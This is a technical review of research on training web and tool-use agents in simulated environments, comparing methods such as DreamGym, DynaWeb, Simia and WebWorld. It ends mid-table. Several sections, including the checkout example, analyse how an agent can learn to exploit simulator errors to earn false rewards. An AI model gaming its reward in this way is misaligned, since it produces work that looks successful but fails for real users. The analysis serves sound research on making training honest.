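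On WebArena-Lite, simulated training scored higher in all six comparisons. Each of the benchmark's 165 tasks is worth about 0.6 percentage points, and the leads range from about 4 to 13 tasks. A single lead of 4 tasks could easily be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for six leads in the same direction.

The paper's text overstates these results. It reports success rates "exceeding 30%" on WebArena for every model, but its own table shows 9.1% to 14.5%. The version Chen and colleagues published at ICLR 2026 keeps both the sentence and the table. This is most likely a slip in wording, since the abstract describes an improvement of over 30% on all baselines. Every model and algorithm did have a relative improvement of more than 30%, with the smallest being 37%, from 7.3% to 10.0%.

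Some of the advantage on WebArena-Lite comes from the generated tasks. The real baseline practised on a fixed set of 647 tasks. When Chen and colleagues switched off task generation, DreamGym's score fell from 13.3% to 7.3%. The 13.3% matches the GRPO score for Llama-3.2-3B, which also reached 7.3% with real training. On WebShop, switching off task generation lowered the score from 63.9% to 57.3%, well below the 65.0% from real training. Simulated pages therefore look less useful than real ones when the tasks are the same, and the simulator's ability to generate suitable new tasks makes up the difference.

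### What the real stage adds

On WebShop, adding the real stage improved on simulated training in all six comparisons, by 3.8 to 11.2 points, and the two-stage agents averaged 70.2%. They also beat the agents trained on 80,000 real transitions in five of the six. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B with PPO, which scored 63.9% with two-stage training and 64.2% with real training. Two-stage training also fell slightly short of real training in two ALFWorld comparisons, although Chen and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms real training.

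On WebArena-Lite, the real stage had no consistent effect. With GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B went from 13.3% to 13.9%, a gain of one task, and Llama-3.1-8B also gained one. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 1.5 points. With PPO, one agent lost two tasks, another did not change, and Qwen-2.5-7B gained 3.9 points, or about six tasks. The average gain was 0.4 points, less than one task. The standard error of a 13% score on 165 tasks is about 2.6 points, so even the largest of these changes could be noise.

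The contrast may arise because one agent has far more successes to learn from. In the roughly 500 attempts of the real stage, an agent that succeeds 62% of the time will produce about 310 successes, and one that succeeds 12% of the time will produce about 60. Those 60 will probably come from a minority of easy tasks, leaving many groups with no successes. Chen and colleagues also report that some WebArena attempts failed to execute properly and that the grader misjudged certain tasks, which would weaken the signal further.

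The WebShop result supports using simulation before real training, but the comparison lacks two controls. No agent in the table trained on 5,000 real transitions without the simulated stage, so the table does not isolate how much that stage saved. The table also has no agent that imitated the recorded trajectories before training on 5,000 real transitions. Imitation is the obvious alternative use of the same recordings, and it needs no simulator.

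### How much real data is "zero"?

Chen and colleagues list zero real transitions for agents trained only in simulation, a count that excludes the recordings used to fit the simulator. The WebShop simulator was fitted on 1,600 human demonstrations and 2,000 trajectories from a scripted expert and random exploration, and the WebArena simulator on 4,800 trajectories. At their estimate of ten steps each, these recordings contain about 36,000 real transitions for WebShop and 48,000 for WebArena.

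Including these recordings, the two-stage method used about 53,000 real transitions on WebArena-Lite, two-thirds as many as the real baseline's 80,000. The paper's figure of less than 10% covers only the new transitions. Reporting these separately makes sense because new rollouts are the expensive part and one simulator can train many agents. But a developer whose website has no recordings would have to collect some first.

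Fewer recordings may be enough to fit a useful simulator. On WebShop, agents trained with a simulator fitted to 10,000 transitions exceeded a 50% success rate. Even with a smaller simulator, based on Llama-3.2-3B and fitted to 20,000 transitions, agents reached about 55%.

The WebArena simulator may also have been trained on recordings of test tasks. Chen and colleagues state that they collected the WebShop simulator's training trajectories only from tasks outside the test set, but they don't say this about the WebArena simulator. Most of its data came from successful attempts by leading agents on the public WebArena leaderboard, and those agents attempt all 812 tasks, including the 165 test tasks in WebArena-Lite. The paper reserves the other 647 tasks for training, and that rule may cover the simulator too, but this isn't clear from either version of the paper.

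If Chen and colleagues did not filter the recordings, roughly a fifth could come from test tasks. The agents would still not have practised those tasks, but they could have seen the pages the tasks require in the simulator. The low scores suggest that any such help was limited, but it could still account for some of a lead of only 4 to 13 tasks.

### A weak opponent on WebArena-Lite

The real-rollout baseline on WebArena ran on four servers, so it could run only four browsing sessions at a time. Chen and colleagues also kept attempts that had failed to execute or that the grader had scored wrongly. They report that simulated training took a third to a fifth as long as real training, but this ratio depends heavily on the four-server limit.

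Training on real rollouts can work far better than this baseline suggests. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on real rollouts for the same 647 tasks, and it scored 44.8% on the same 165 test tasks. After simulated training in DreamGym, the same model scored 9.1% or 10.9%, depending on the algorithm.

Before any reinforcement learning, Wei and colleagues trained their agent to imitate recorded actions, a method called behaviour cloning, whereas Chen and colleagues' real baseline started from general-purpose models. Cloning alone, on 9,460 public trajectories, raised Llama-3.1-8B from 8.5% to 20.6%. When Wei and colleagues skipped this stage with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, it started at 6.1% and got slightly worse during training on real rollouts. They suggest that without cloning, the model often produced incomplete commands and so rarely earned a reward. The scores of Chen and colleagues'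 real baseline, 4.8% to 7.3%, fit the same explanation.

The WebArena-Lite results therefore show that simulated practice can improve an untrained agent when real practice barely can, but not that simulation beats real training for an agent that already knows how to browse. Even the first finding is uncertain, because starting scores depend on the prompt. With the prompt that Wei and colleagues used, Llama-3.1-8B solved 14 of the 165 tasks before any training, and after GRPO in DreamGym it solved 15.

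Imitation also worked much less well for Chen and colleagues, whose imitation-trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.5%, against 20.6% for Wei and colleagues' version, which had several times as many trajectories to learn from. A better test would start every method from the same imitation-trained agent. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which trains agents on WebArena-Lite's real pages, controls the starting conditions of its learned methods for this reason. Ding and colleagues begin DynaWeb's simulated training with an agent already fine-tuned for browsing, so their results bear more directly on what simulation adds after imitation.

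### Simia: a simulator that explains mistakes

Training in simulation has also beaten training in real environments that worked properly. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, tested this on OfficeBench, whose tasks involve documents, spreadsheets, calendars and email. The agent calls software tools instead of clicking through web pages, so the result applies to web agents only by analogy.

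Their system, Simia, uses OpenAI's o4-mini as the simulator, with no additional training. The simulator's prompt contains the tool specifications, the reply format, the history of the attempt and one example trajectory. The simulator writes the result of every tool call and, at the end, judges whether the agent completed the task. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, first imitated synthetic trajectories generated from 76 recorded ones. It then trained for 64 steps with GRPO on tasks that involve a single application, while the test tasks involve two or three.

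| Training after imitation | Two-application tasks | Three-application tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| GRPO in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| GRPO in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li, Inan and colleagues attribute the difference to richer feedback. In their example, when an agent fails to schedule an event, the real software returns a short, fixed error message, while the simulator returns one explaining that the event overlaps with a lunch break. The agent then changes the time and earns the reward. Such feedback leads to successes the agent would otherwise have missed, which group-relative training needs. The survey by Li and colleagues suggests that simulated environments give more consistent signals than noisy real ones. That does not fit this example, in which the real messages were fixed and the simulator generated its replies with some randomness.

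The richer feedback may help because a better model is coaching the agent. On the same tests, o4-mini scores 86.3% and 70.9%, far above the agent, and its explanations of what went wrong pass on some of that ability. If coaching accounts for the benefit, simulating the environment is not necessary to get it. A developer could run the real software and have o4-mini explain the error messages, which would keep the outcomes accurate. Li, Inan and colleagues do not report this comparison. The two runs may also have been graded differently, because o4-mini decided the rewards in the simulated one.

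The lead is also small. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of 51 and 55 tasks. If so, simulated training won by two tasks on the first and about three on the second. Still, the agent did no worse in the real software, where it no longer received the detailed explanations, so what it learned from them was not merely how to score well in the simulator.

### Qwen-AgentWorld: a search engine that withholds answers

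*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained language models to simulate seven kinds of environment, including web browsing, software tools and search. It then used the simulator to train a search agent, making the practice harder.

The team built 1,000 fictional worlds, each around a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts. One world contains a ranking of the smartphone market in 2029, with real brands and invented models. A database query supplies the correct answer to each training question. Because the facts are invented, the agent cannot answer from memory, and it cannot later mistake a simulated fact for a real one. The team instructed the simulator to write search results that "tease information without fully answering", so the agent has to open pages to get complete answers.

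In the test, WideSearch, agents fill in tables with information from the real web. The item-level F1 score combines the share of the agent's cells that are correct with the share of the required cells that the agent found. The agent scored 34.0% before training. Within the first 60 training steps, it reached 50.3% when trained in the simulator, while a copy trained with a live search engine reached 45.6%.

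Both agents also cut their searches from about 5 to 3.5 per attempt. The simulator-trained agent opened more pages, going from 2.5 to 4 per attempt, while the agent trained on live search went from 2.5 to 1.5 because real search results often already contained the answer. The Qwen Team conclude that controlled difficulty trained a skill that the live search engine did not require. This explanation is convincing for WideSearch, where an agent needs many details to complete a table. For questions that a search result can answer, opening more pages would waste steps.

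However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of simulation. A live search engine cannot answer questions about an invented world, so the two agents must have practised on different questions. The simulator's questions came from databases, which resemble the tables that WideSearch requires. The team could also have made the agent open pages without any simulation by shortening the live search engine's results.

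Another of the team's experiments suggests that 45.6% is not hard to reach. They trained the same starting model to predict how environments respond, with no searching or tool use. Its WideSearch score rose from 33.4% to 46.2%, slightly above the 45.6% reached after 60 steps of training with live search. The starting model scored 34.0% and 33.4% in two separate measurements, so noise in the test probably does not explain the simulator's 4.7-point lead, though differences between training runs might.

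### The case for simulation alone

Saving time and money is one argument for leaving out real rollouts. The Qwen Team name two other benefits of simulation, scale and control. One simulator can simulate many environments without dedicated infrastructure for each. A developer can tell it to return errors, split results over several pages or make half of a batch operation fail, so an agent can practise these situations far more often than they occur naturally. The agent can also practise irreversible actions without consequences.

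*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) takes the idea furthest. A free language model with 8 billion parameters writes the tasks, simulates both the user and the tools, and judges the results. Training adjusts the difficulty to the agent. The paper's rationale is that real software services are usually expensive and unstable. But if the same model simulates the tools and grades the results, a mistake about how a tool works can affect both, and nothing inside the training loop would expose it.

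The Qwen Team's own results show how much simulation depends on real information. The team used the simulator to train an agent to use software tools, then tested it on two benchmarks of real tool use. When the simulator had no special instructions, training lowered the agent's score on one benchmark from 32.4% to 31.5% and raised it on the other from 21.5% to 24.6%. With instructions, the scores rose to 36.1% and 33.8%. The instructions, which the team derived from recorded attempts in real environments, described the tools, the hidden contents of databases, the errors to introduce and the conditions for success. They made the practice both better grounded and harder, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

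The benefit was slight for browser tasks. On the second benchmark's 21 tasks that use WebArena's sites, the agent completed 7 (33.3%) before training, 6 (28.6%) after simulated training without instructions, and 8 (38.1%) after simulated training with instructions.

The quality of the simulator matters too. In a test on everyday digital tasks such as scheduling and sorting email, training with a specialised simulator raised an agent's score on one benchmark from 47.9 to 55.0. Training with a general-purpose Qwen model as the simulator left the score almost unchanged at 47.8. The specialised simulator had learned from more than 10 million recorded trajectories in real environments. An agent can therefore train without real rollouts of its own, but this relies on the large amount of real experience that others have already collected.

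Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, tested seven leading language models as simulators and found that they were markedly worse at predicting the results of actions that change the environment than of actions that leave it unchanged. Searching for a product changes nothing in the shop, while placing an order changes the stock, the customer's account and what later pages should show. WideSearch consists mostly of searching and reading, as does WebShop until the final purchase. Success with simulated training on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about tasks such as editing a profile or cancelling an order, in which every later page depends on whether the simulator has kept track of the change.

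## What happens when real and simulated trajectories share each update?

DreamGym's agents reached real pages only after simulated training had finished. DynaWeb, which Ding and colleagues published in January 2026, puts real and simulated trajectories into the same policy update. With this training, the agent's success rate on WebArena rose from 15.8% to 31.0%. Without the real trajectories, the agent ended up worse than a supervised baseline.

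The real trajectories in DynaWeb are recorded demonstrations, which contain nothing about the current agent's behaviour, and the starting agent had already learned from the same recordings. Further imitation could therefore account for some of the gain, though probably not all of it, so the gain is not clear evidence that real data stops an agent from exploiting its simulator.

### How DynaWeb fills a batch

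The recordings come from a dataset that Murty, Zhu and colleagues describe in *NNetNav* (2024). A Llama-3.1-70B model explored websites without a task. Every four steps, the same model tried to write an instruction that the steps so far would fulfil. If the result was convincing, the instruction and the steps became a demonstration; otherwise, the exploration ended. This produced about 10,300 demonstrations on the 20 websites that WebArena and WebVoyager use for testing. No person produced or checked the demonstrations, although Ding and colleagues call them "gold-standard".

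Some records may not even show what each action led to. The model had explored without knowing the instruction, so Murty and colleagues had it write a new, more suitable action for each recorded page, but the next page in the record still came from the original action. To limit this problem, they also had the model attempt each instruction twice from the beginning and kept the best of the three records. Ding and colleagues limited it further by removing inconsistent transitions before training their simulator.

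DynaWeb uses this dataset at every stage. Murty and colleagues had used it to fine-tune the starting agent, a Llama-3.1-8B. Ding and colleagues used it to fine-tune two simulators from GPT-oss-120b, one for WebArena's sites and one for live sites. It also provides the starting pages for simulated attempts and the demonstrations mixed with those attempts in each batch.

A simulated attempt works like this:

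1. DynaWeb picks a page from a recorded trajectory, either the first page or one from partway through.
2. The agent issues a command, and the simulator describes what would change and writes the next page.
3. This repeats until the agent stops, the simulator writes a final page, or the attempt reaches five steps.
4. A model reads the record and gives a reward of 1 if it considers the task complete, and 0 otherwise.

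DynaWeb then replaces a random half of the simulated trajectories with demonstrations. Starting partway through a task matters because of the five-step limit. About 89% of the demonstrations on WebArena's sites contain five or more actions, so an agent that always started from the first page would rarely practise the end of a task.

The paper is inconsistent about several of these details. Its list of settings gives a limit of ten steps, although an average of four or five would be compatible with both figures. One caption refers to a "small fraction" of real trajectories, while the experimental setup specifies 50%. The introduction mentions real attempts by the current agent, but the method includes none. Li and colleagues' survey adds to the confusion by describing a simulator that improves alongside the agent, but DynaWeb's simulators trained for one pass through the recordings and then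 stayed fixed.

### The sequence-level update

DynaWeb uses group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a variant of GRPO that Zheng, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025). For a group of $G$ trajectories, training increases

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(s_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(s_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right], \qquad s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

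The symbols mean the following:

- $y_i$ is all the text the agent generated in trajectory $i$, including its reasoning and actions but not the pages, and $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens.
- $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy as training changes it.
- $s_i$ is the probability ratio, averaged over the tokens by a geometric mean.
- $A_i$ is the group-relative advantage, calculated as in GRPO.
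- The clip function moves any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ to the nearest end of that range.

The ratio is needed because developers usually split a large batch into smaller ones and update the policy after each. By the second small batch, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the attempts, and the ratio corrects for the difference. GRPO calculates a separate ratio for every token. Zheng and colleagues argue that this adds noise, which accumulates over long texts, and that the correction should apply to the whole text because the reward is given for the whole text.

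Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy. Suppose an update makes the tokens of a successful attempt 0.05% more probable on average, raising $s_i$ to 1.0005. Zheng and colleagues set the upper limit at 1.0004 in their experiments, so this attempt would have no further effect until the next batch.

### Scores on WebArena and WebVoyager

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the five WebArena sites and the 13 WebVoyager sites that Ding and colleagues report.

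| Agent | Training | WebArena | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNetNav (starting agent) | Imitation | 15.8 | 28.5 |
| Go-Browse | Imitation of successes found by exploring sites | 22.3 | 29.4 |
| Lookahead | None with the simulator, which only helps the agent compare actions during the test | 22.4 | 25.1 |
| WebRL | Reinforcement learning from stored attempts on working sites | 26.7 | 30.8 |
| DynaWeb | Simulated attempts mixed with demonstrations | 31.0 | 35.4 |

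DynaWeb's gain over its starting agent on WebArena is far too large to be chance. Its lead over WebRL is less certain, because 4.3 percentage points would be about two standard errors with 812 independent tasks. That lead may also reflect more than the training method. Ding and colleagues say only that their WebRL agent builds on Llama-3.1-8B, so it may not have started from the NNetNav agent.

DynaWeb scored highest on four of the five WebArena sites and ten of the 13 WebVoyager sites. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works across different kinds of site, but the scores for individual sites are unstable. Murty and colleagues report 26.3% on the forum and 13.0% on the shop for their WebArena agent, NNetNav. Ding and colleagues report 16.4% and 25.9% for NNetNav, even though the two overall averages are within a point of each other.

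On WebVoyager, DynaWeb gained 6.9 points overall after additional training, but two measurements of the starting agent differ by about as much. Murty and colleagues reported 35.2% for this agent, the version trained on live sites, while Ding and colleagues measured 28.5%. The lower figure is the better baseline for DynaWeb's 35.4%, because live sites change and some had become inaccessible to Ding and colleagues.

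Neither benchmark tests the agent on unfamiliar websites, because the recordings come from the test sites. Familiarity with a site helps considerably. In Murty and colleagues' experiments, an agent that imitated demonstrations from WebArena's sites scored 16.3% on WebArena, while one that imitated demonstrations from live sites scored 9.5%.

### How accurate the simulator is, and for how long

Ding and colleagues measured the simulator's accuracy separately for two kinds of action. For actions that change only part of a page, such as opening a menu, the simulator's description matched the reference description 97% of the time. GPT-oss-120b wrote the reference descriptions, so this figure measures agreement with another model's account of the change.

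Other actions load a new page. These made up 36% of the recorded actions. GPT-5 scored the simulator's predictions for them from 0 to 1 on each of four criteria: whether the simulator understood the action, reasoned correctly about its effect, produced the right page and avoided invented content. The average total was 3.4 out of 4, and about 12% of the predictions were completely wrong.

These figures help explain why attempts of four or five simulated steps gave the best results. If 12% of new pages are completely wrong and 36% of actions load a new page, about 4% of steps lead to a completely wrong page. If errors were independent, about 20% of five-step attempts and 36% of ten-step attempts would include at least one such page. The real rates are probably higher, because in a simulated attempt the agent goes beyond the recorded actions and each prediction builds on the previous one. Shorter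 attempts contain fewer errors, but according to Ding and colleagues they were too short for the agent to learn to complete tasks.

### What demonstrations do inside a group

Ding and colleagues also varied the percentage of real trajectories. Agents trained only on simulated trajectories tended to score below the supervised baseline. With about 40% real trajectories, agents scored well above that baseline, and adding more brought diminishing returns. The percentage does not include the recordings used to train the simulator.

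Ding and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of real data can "correct systematic model biases", but it cannot correct the simulator, which does not change while the agent trains. The real demonstrations can change only the agent, and the advantage formula shows how.

The table uses an example group of eight trajectories, with four demonstrations and four simulated attempts at the same task. Ding and colleagues do not say how they score demonstrations, so the table's reward of 1 for each demonstration is an assumption.

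| Simulated successes | Advantage of a demonstration | Advantage of a simulated success | Advantage of a simulated failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | +1.00 | – | −1.00 |
| 1 of 4 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 2 of 4 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 | – |

Demonstrations have the most influence when every simulated attempt in a group fails. The agent can't learn anything from that group's rewards, but a demonstration gives it a successful attempt to imitate. This alone could make mixed batches better than purely simulated ones, even if the simulator had no exploitable errors.

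The table also shows why demonstrations are a weak defence against exploitation. A false success in the simulator gets the same reward as a demonstration, so its advantage can never be negative. As the agent learns to exploit an error, more of its simulated attempts succeed, and the demonstrations' advantage shrinks. If every simulated attempt succeeds through the error, the demonstrations have no effect.

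In the earlier checkout example, simulated attempts succeeded 90% of the time if they skipped the phone field and 60% of the time if they filled it in. Demonstrations do not change either rate. If every demonstration includes filling in the field, imitating them offers some protection by making the agent more likely to fill it in, but no trajectory in the batch shows that skipping it fails.

New real rollouts would show this. If half the attempts took place in the real shop, where skipping the field always fails, skipping would succeed 45% of the time overall. Filling in the field would still succeed 60% of the time, so training would discourage skipping. This correction would keep working as the agent exploited the simulator more often, because it would also skip the field in more of its real attempts.

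Demonstrations can make training more stable by keeping the agent close to behaviour that worked for another model. New rollouts can also help by testing what the agent itself has started to do.

### The wrong denominator

The GSPO formula assumes that $\pi_{\text{old}}$ generated every trajectory in the group. DynaWeb applies it to demonstrations too, although a different, larger model generated them.

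Importance sampling is the standard way to learn about one policy from another policy's behaviour. It multiplies each sample by its probability under the first policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. Suppose a shopper can find a product through the search box or the category menu. The demonstrator uses the search box 80% of the time, and the current agent uses it 10% of the time. When learning about the agent from the demonstrator, each choice of the search box is therefore weighted by 0.1 / 0.8, or 0.125.

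| Route | Demonstrator's probability | Agent's probability | Correct weight | Weight in DynaWeb's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search box | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Category menu | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 1 |

Ten demonstrations would typically include eight that use the search box and two that use the menu. The correct weights change these totals to 1 for the search box and 9 for the menu, which matches how often the agent uses each. DynaWeb's formula divides the agent's probability by the agent's earlier probability, so before the first update the weight is always 1. The totals stay at 8 and 2, and the update treats the agent as if it already used the search box more often.

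If the demonstrations all have positive advantages, training on them pushes the agent towards the search box even if the menu works just as well. This could happen even if the agent does worse with search than with the menu, because a set of successful demonstrations leaves out the failures.

In the gradient that Zheng and colleagues derive, a demonstration contributes its advantage multiplied by the gradient of the average log-probability of its tokens, as long as the ratio is 1. This is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning update scaled by the advantage. Ding and colleagues write that mixing in demonstrations preserves the on-policy signal, the signal from the agent's own behaviour. That is true of the simulated half of the batch, but the demonstrations in the other half train the agent by weighted imitation.

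Putting the demonstrator's probability in the denominator would not fix this, because GSPO takes the geometric mean of the ratio over all tokens. If the demonstrator and the agent differ on only one token out of 100, and the correct weight for that token is 0.125, the averaged ratio is $0.125^{1/100}$, or about 0.98, so the demonstration would keep nearly all its influence. The averaging suits the small differences between successive versions of one policy but not large differences between two models.

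It is unclear how much harm the bias does. In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), models received hints on hard problems, and training treated their answers as if they had come without hints. The gradient grew, and rewards eventually collapsed. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) also found training unstable when it compared hinted answers with the unhinted policy, but removing the clipping made it stable again.

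However, *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) used GSPO to train a model on mathematics, once with the ratio as a weight and once without, and the two learning curves mostly overlapped. This suggests that GSPO works because of clipping. But the experiment did not mix in demonstrations from another model, so leaving out the weight caused much less distortion.

The bias in DynaWeb is probably milder than in the search-box example, because its starting agent had already trained on the demonstrations and so would assign them a fairly high probability. Ding and colleagues do not report a collapse.

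Other systems handle the mismatch explicitly. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) also replaces failed attempts with correct ones, but it divides by their probability under the hinted policy that produced them. *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, first turns expert trajectories into ones the agent generates itself. It then adds these as guidance only when the agent's own attempts fail.

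### Separating imitation from correction

The most useful missing experiment is to train the same NNetNav agent on the same demonstrations for the same number of updates, but without the simulator. This run would have to use supervised fine-tuning, because the advantages are all zero when every trajectory in a group is a demonstration with a reward of 1. If the resulting agent also scored about 31% on WebArena, the simulated attempts would have added little.

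Yan, Li and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for mathematics in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025). In their method, LUFFY, each group contains one demonstration from a stronger model and seven attempts by the model being trained. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
| Imitation alone | 44.1 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.5 |
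| Reinforcement learning with an added imitation loss | 40.1 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 |

Imitation alone produced about four-fifths of LUFFY's improvement. Mixing the demonstrations into each group added 1.9 points over using the same kind of data in a separate first stage. Adding an imitation loss to reinforcement learning made it worse. The benefit of demonstrations therefore depends on how training uses them. LUFFY gives them a separate probability ratio and increases the influence of tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The model's own attempts also had reliable rewards because a program checked the answers, an advantage that DynaWeb's simulated attempts lack.

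One of DynaWeb's ablations comes close to the missing experiment. Ding and colleagues replaced the trained simulator with an ordinary GPT-oss-120b and kept the rest of the training procedure the same.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Untrained simulator | Trained simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 15.8% | 20.9% | 31.0% |
| WebVoyager | 28.5% | 28.6% | 35.4% |

Both versions used the same proportion of demonstrations, so the differences of 10.1 points on WebArena and 6.8 on WebVoyager must come from the simulator or from chance. This is the best evidence that DynaWeb's gains come from more than imitation, but it does not show how much imitation contributed. The untrained simulator may have harmed the agent and cancelled out some of the benefit of the demonstrations, in which case imitation alone would score higher than 20.9%.

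A second experiment would test whether real data prevents the agent from exploiting the simulator. One run would keep the demonstrations, and the other would replace them with the same number of new WebArena rollouts by the current agent, graded by WebArena's own programs. At regular intervals, developers would repeat the agent's simulated attempts in the real sandbox, starting from the same state. If demonstrations prevent exploitation, simulated and real success should stay close in both runs. If they only give the agent actions to imitate, its real score may still rise, but the gap between simulated and real success should grow more in the run with demonstrations.

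This experiment is feasible because WebArena's operators can reset its sites, but repeating an attempt that began partway through a task would require recreating that state first. DynaWeb's published results include only final scores in the test environments, so they don't show whether simulated success rose faster than real success during training. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the agents trained only in simulation failed because they exploited the simulator's errors or for some other reason, such as having too few successes to learn from.

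### What came after DynaWeb

No one appears to have independently replicated DynaWeb. The paper lists its project page as "Coming-Soon", and *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites the system without rerunning it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) notes that CAPTCHAs, changing advertisements and network failures are hard for a simulator like DynaWeb's to predict. Demonstrations may not help much with these problems either, since removing incomplete trajectories also tends to remove the attempts they interrupted.

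Later systems have mostly trained on either real or simulated rollouts. *WM-R1* (2026) trains agents for mobile apps entirely in a simulator that predicts screenshots. Yang and colleagues train OpenWebRL's agents on live websites after a short supervised stage. Neither mixes new real rollouts with simulated ones in the same batch, and no published web agent has clearly been trained this way.

*PRO-CUA* (2026) comes close. Its agent first attempts tasks in a live environment, and training keeps the pages it reached. For each page, the current agent proposes several new actions, and a model grades them without carrying them out. The pages therefore reflect the agent's own behavior, unlike those in DynaWeb's demonstrations. But on the checkout page with the empty field, the grader would still have to predict what clicking "Place order" would do.

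In robotics, *AcceRL* (2026) combines the two sources more closely. Its agent makes a new attempt in the real environment, which becomes training data for the simulator and then supplies the starting points for many simulated attempts. The simulator and the simulated attempts therefore follow the agent as its behaviour changes, whereas in DynaWeb both depend on recordings made before training began.

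## How do new real rollouts correct the simulator?

The demonstrations in DynaWeb train the agent directly and leave the simulator unchanged. New real rollouts can also help the agent indirectly if developers use them to retrain the simulator and the agent then practises in the improved version. Experiments in several environments suggest that this retraining keeps a simulator accurate as the agent changes. It is less clear whether retraining produces better web agents, because researchers working on the web systems described here did not compare training in a retrained simulator with training in a frozen one.

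### From a failed order to a corrected prediction

In the checkout example, the simulator predicts a confirmation page after every click on "Place order", because its recordings contain only completed forms. Real rollouts can correct this in four steps:

1. The current agent attempts tasks in the real shop. In some attempts it leaves the phone field empty, and the shop returns an error message.
2. Developers divide the rollouts into transitions and add these to the simulator's training data.
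3. They fine-tune the simulator to predict the next page in each transition.
4. The agent trains in the updated simulator, where clicking with the field empty now leads to an error, so skipping the field no longer earns a reward.

These rollouts don't need to be graded. The page the shop returned is the correct output for the simulator even when the agent fails its task, so failed attempts are as usable as successful ones.

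The attempts should come from the current agent, because the more often it skips the field, the more error messages its rollouts supply.

Older data can still outweigh the new attempts. Suppose the simulator's training data contains 1,000 clicks with the field filled in, and developers add 100 new attempts, half of which skip the field. The data now contains 1,050 confirmations and 50 errors. The simulator can predict both outcomes correctly if it takes the field into account, but if it overlooks the field, it will predict an error only about 5% of the time, and most of the false confirmations will remain. Giving the new attempts more weight makes it predict errors more often, but it still has to learn which detail of the page determines the outcome.

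### WebWorld: one fit on a large corpus

A developer can also try to cover so much of the web in advance that the agent rarely reaches anything unfamiliar. Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, collected trajectories from public websites in three ways:

- Crawlers chose random actions, such as clicking buttons and filling in forms, for 3 to 10 steps per site. This produced 293,511 trajectories.
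- Language-model agents explored sites for up to 30 steps, setting their own goals. This produced 38,356 trajectories.
- Agents attempted generated tasks, such as booking a flight. Xiao and colleagues kept only the successful attempts, 94,001 in all.

The three collection methods supplied about 426,000 trajectories, which make up 40% of the 1.06 million training items and 80% of the data by file size. Another 547,758 items are general chat, question-and-answer data and verbal descriptions of page changes, so the paper's description of its training data as more than a million real-world trajectories is misleading.

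Xiao and colleagues trained simulators of three sizes on one pass through this data, then on 1,000 examples with written reasoning. They did not update the simulators after that, and none of the data came from the agents they later trained.

To train those agents, the researchers had an agent pursue vague goals inside the simulator and used a language model to turn each attempt into a specific task. The agent then attempted these tasks. They trained Qwen3 models to imitate 8,000 successful trajectories. On WebArena, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 9.8% to 20.7% and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 15.1% to 24.3%. On MiniWoB++, a set of short browser exercises, their success rates rose by 9.9 and 8.3 percentage points.

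A simulator fitted only once can therefore generate useful training data for an agent whose rollouts it was not fitted on. The experiment does not show how much the simulator's accuracy contributed, because it includes no agent trained to imitate 8,000 real trajectories or 8,000 from a weaker simulator. Imitation alone can greatly improve an untrained model, as it did for Wei and colleagues' agent.

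Xiao and colleagues report that their simulator is too optimistic and tends to predict the outcome the agent appears to be aiming for. This may be partly due to how they prepared the data. They removed transitions in which an action caused no visible change, so the simulator had little chance to learn that a click may do nothing. They also told the exploring agents not to make payments, and one set of instructions also prohibited submitting forms, posting, registering and logging in. These precautions are sensible on other people's websites, but they leave the simulator with few examples of the actions whose consequences matter most.

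### WebEvolver: alternating rounds

In *WebEvolver*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead trained the simulator on their agent's own rollouts. They started both the agent and the simulator from Llama-3.3-70B, and also used that model as the judge. The training set contained 1,516 tasks on live websites.

1. The original model attempts the tasks, and the judge selects the attempts it considers successful.
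2. These attempts train a first agent to choose actions and a first simulator to predict pages.
3. The first agent attempts the tasks again. Its successes join the earlier ones, and the combined set trains a second agent and a second simulator.
4. The first agent, which had scored slightly higher than the second, practises in the second simulator for up to seven steps per attempt. It practises only tasks that had not succeeded in either real round.
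5. The judge selects the successful simulated attempts, which train the final agent together with the real ones.

The published experiment trains the simulator twice on real rollouts, then trains the agent once on simulated attempts. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a repeating cycle in which each updated simulator supplies data for the next agent. The experiment completes this step only once, and the final agent collects no rollouts for a third simulator.

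The table gives success rates in percent on two benchmarks of live websites.

| Agent | WebVoyager (473 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (53 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.0 | 18.9 |
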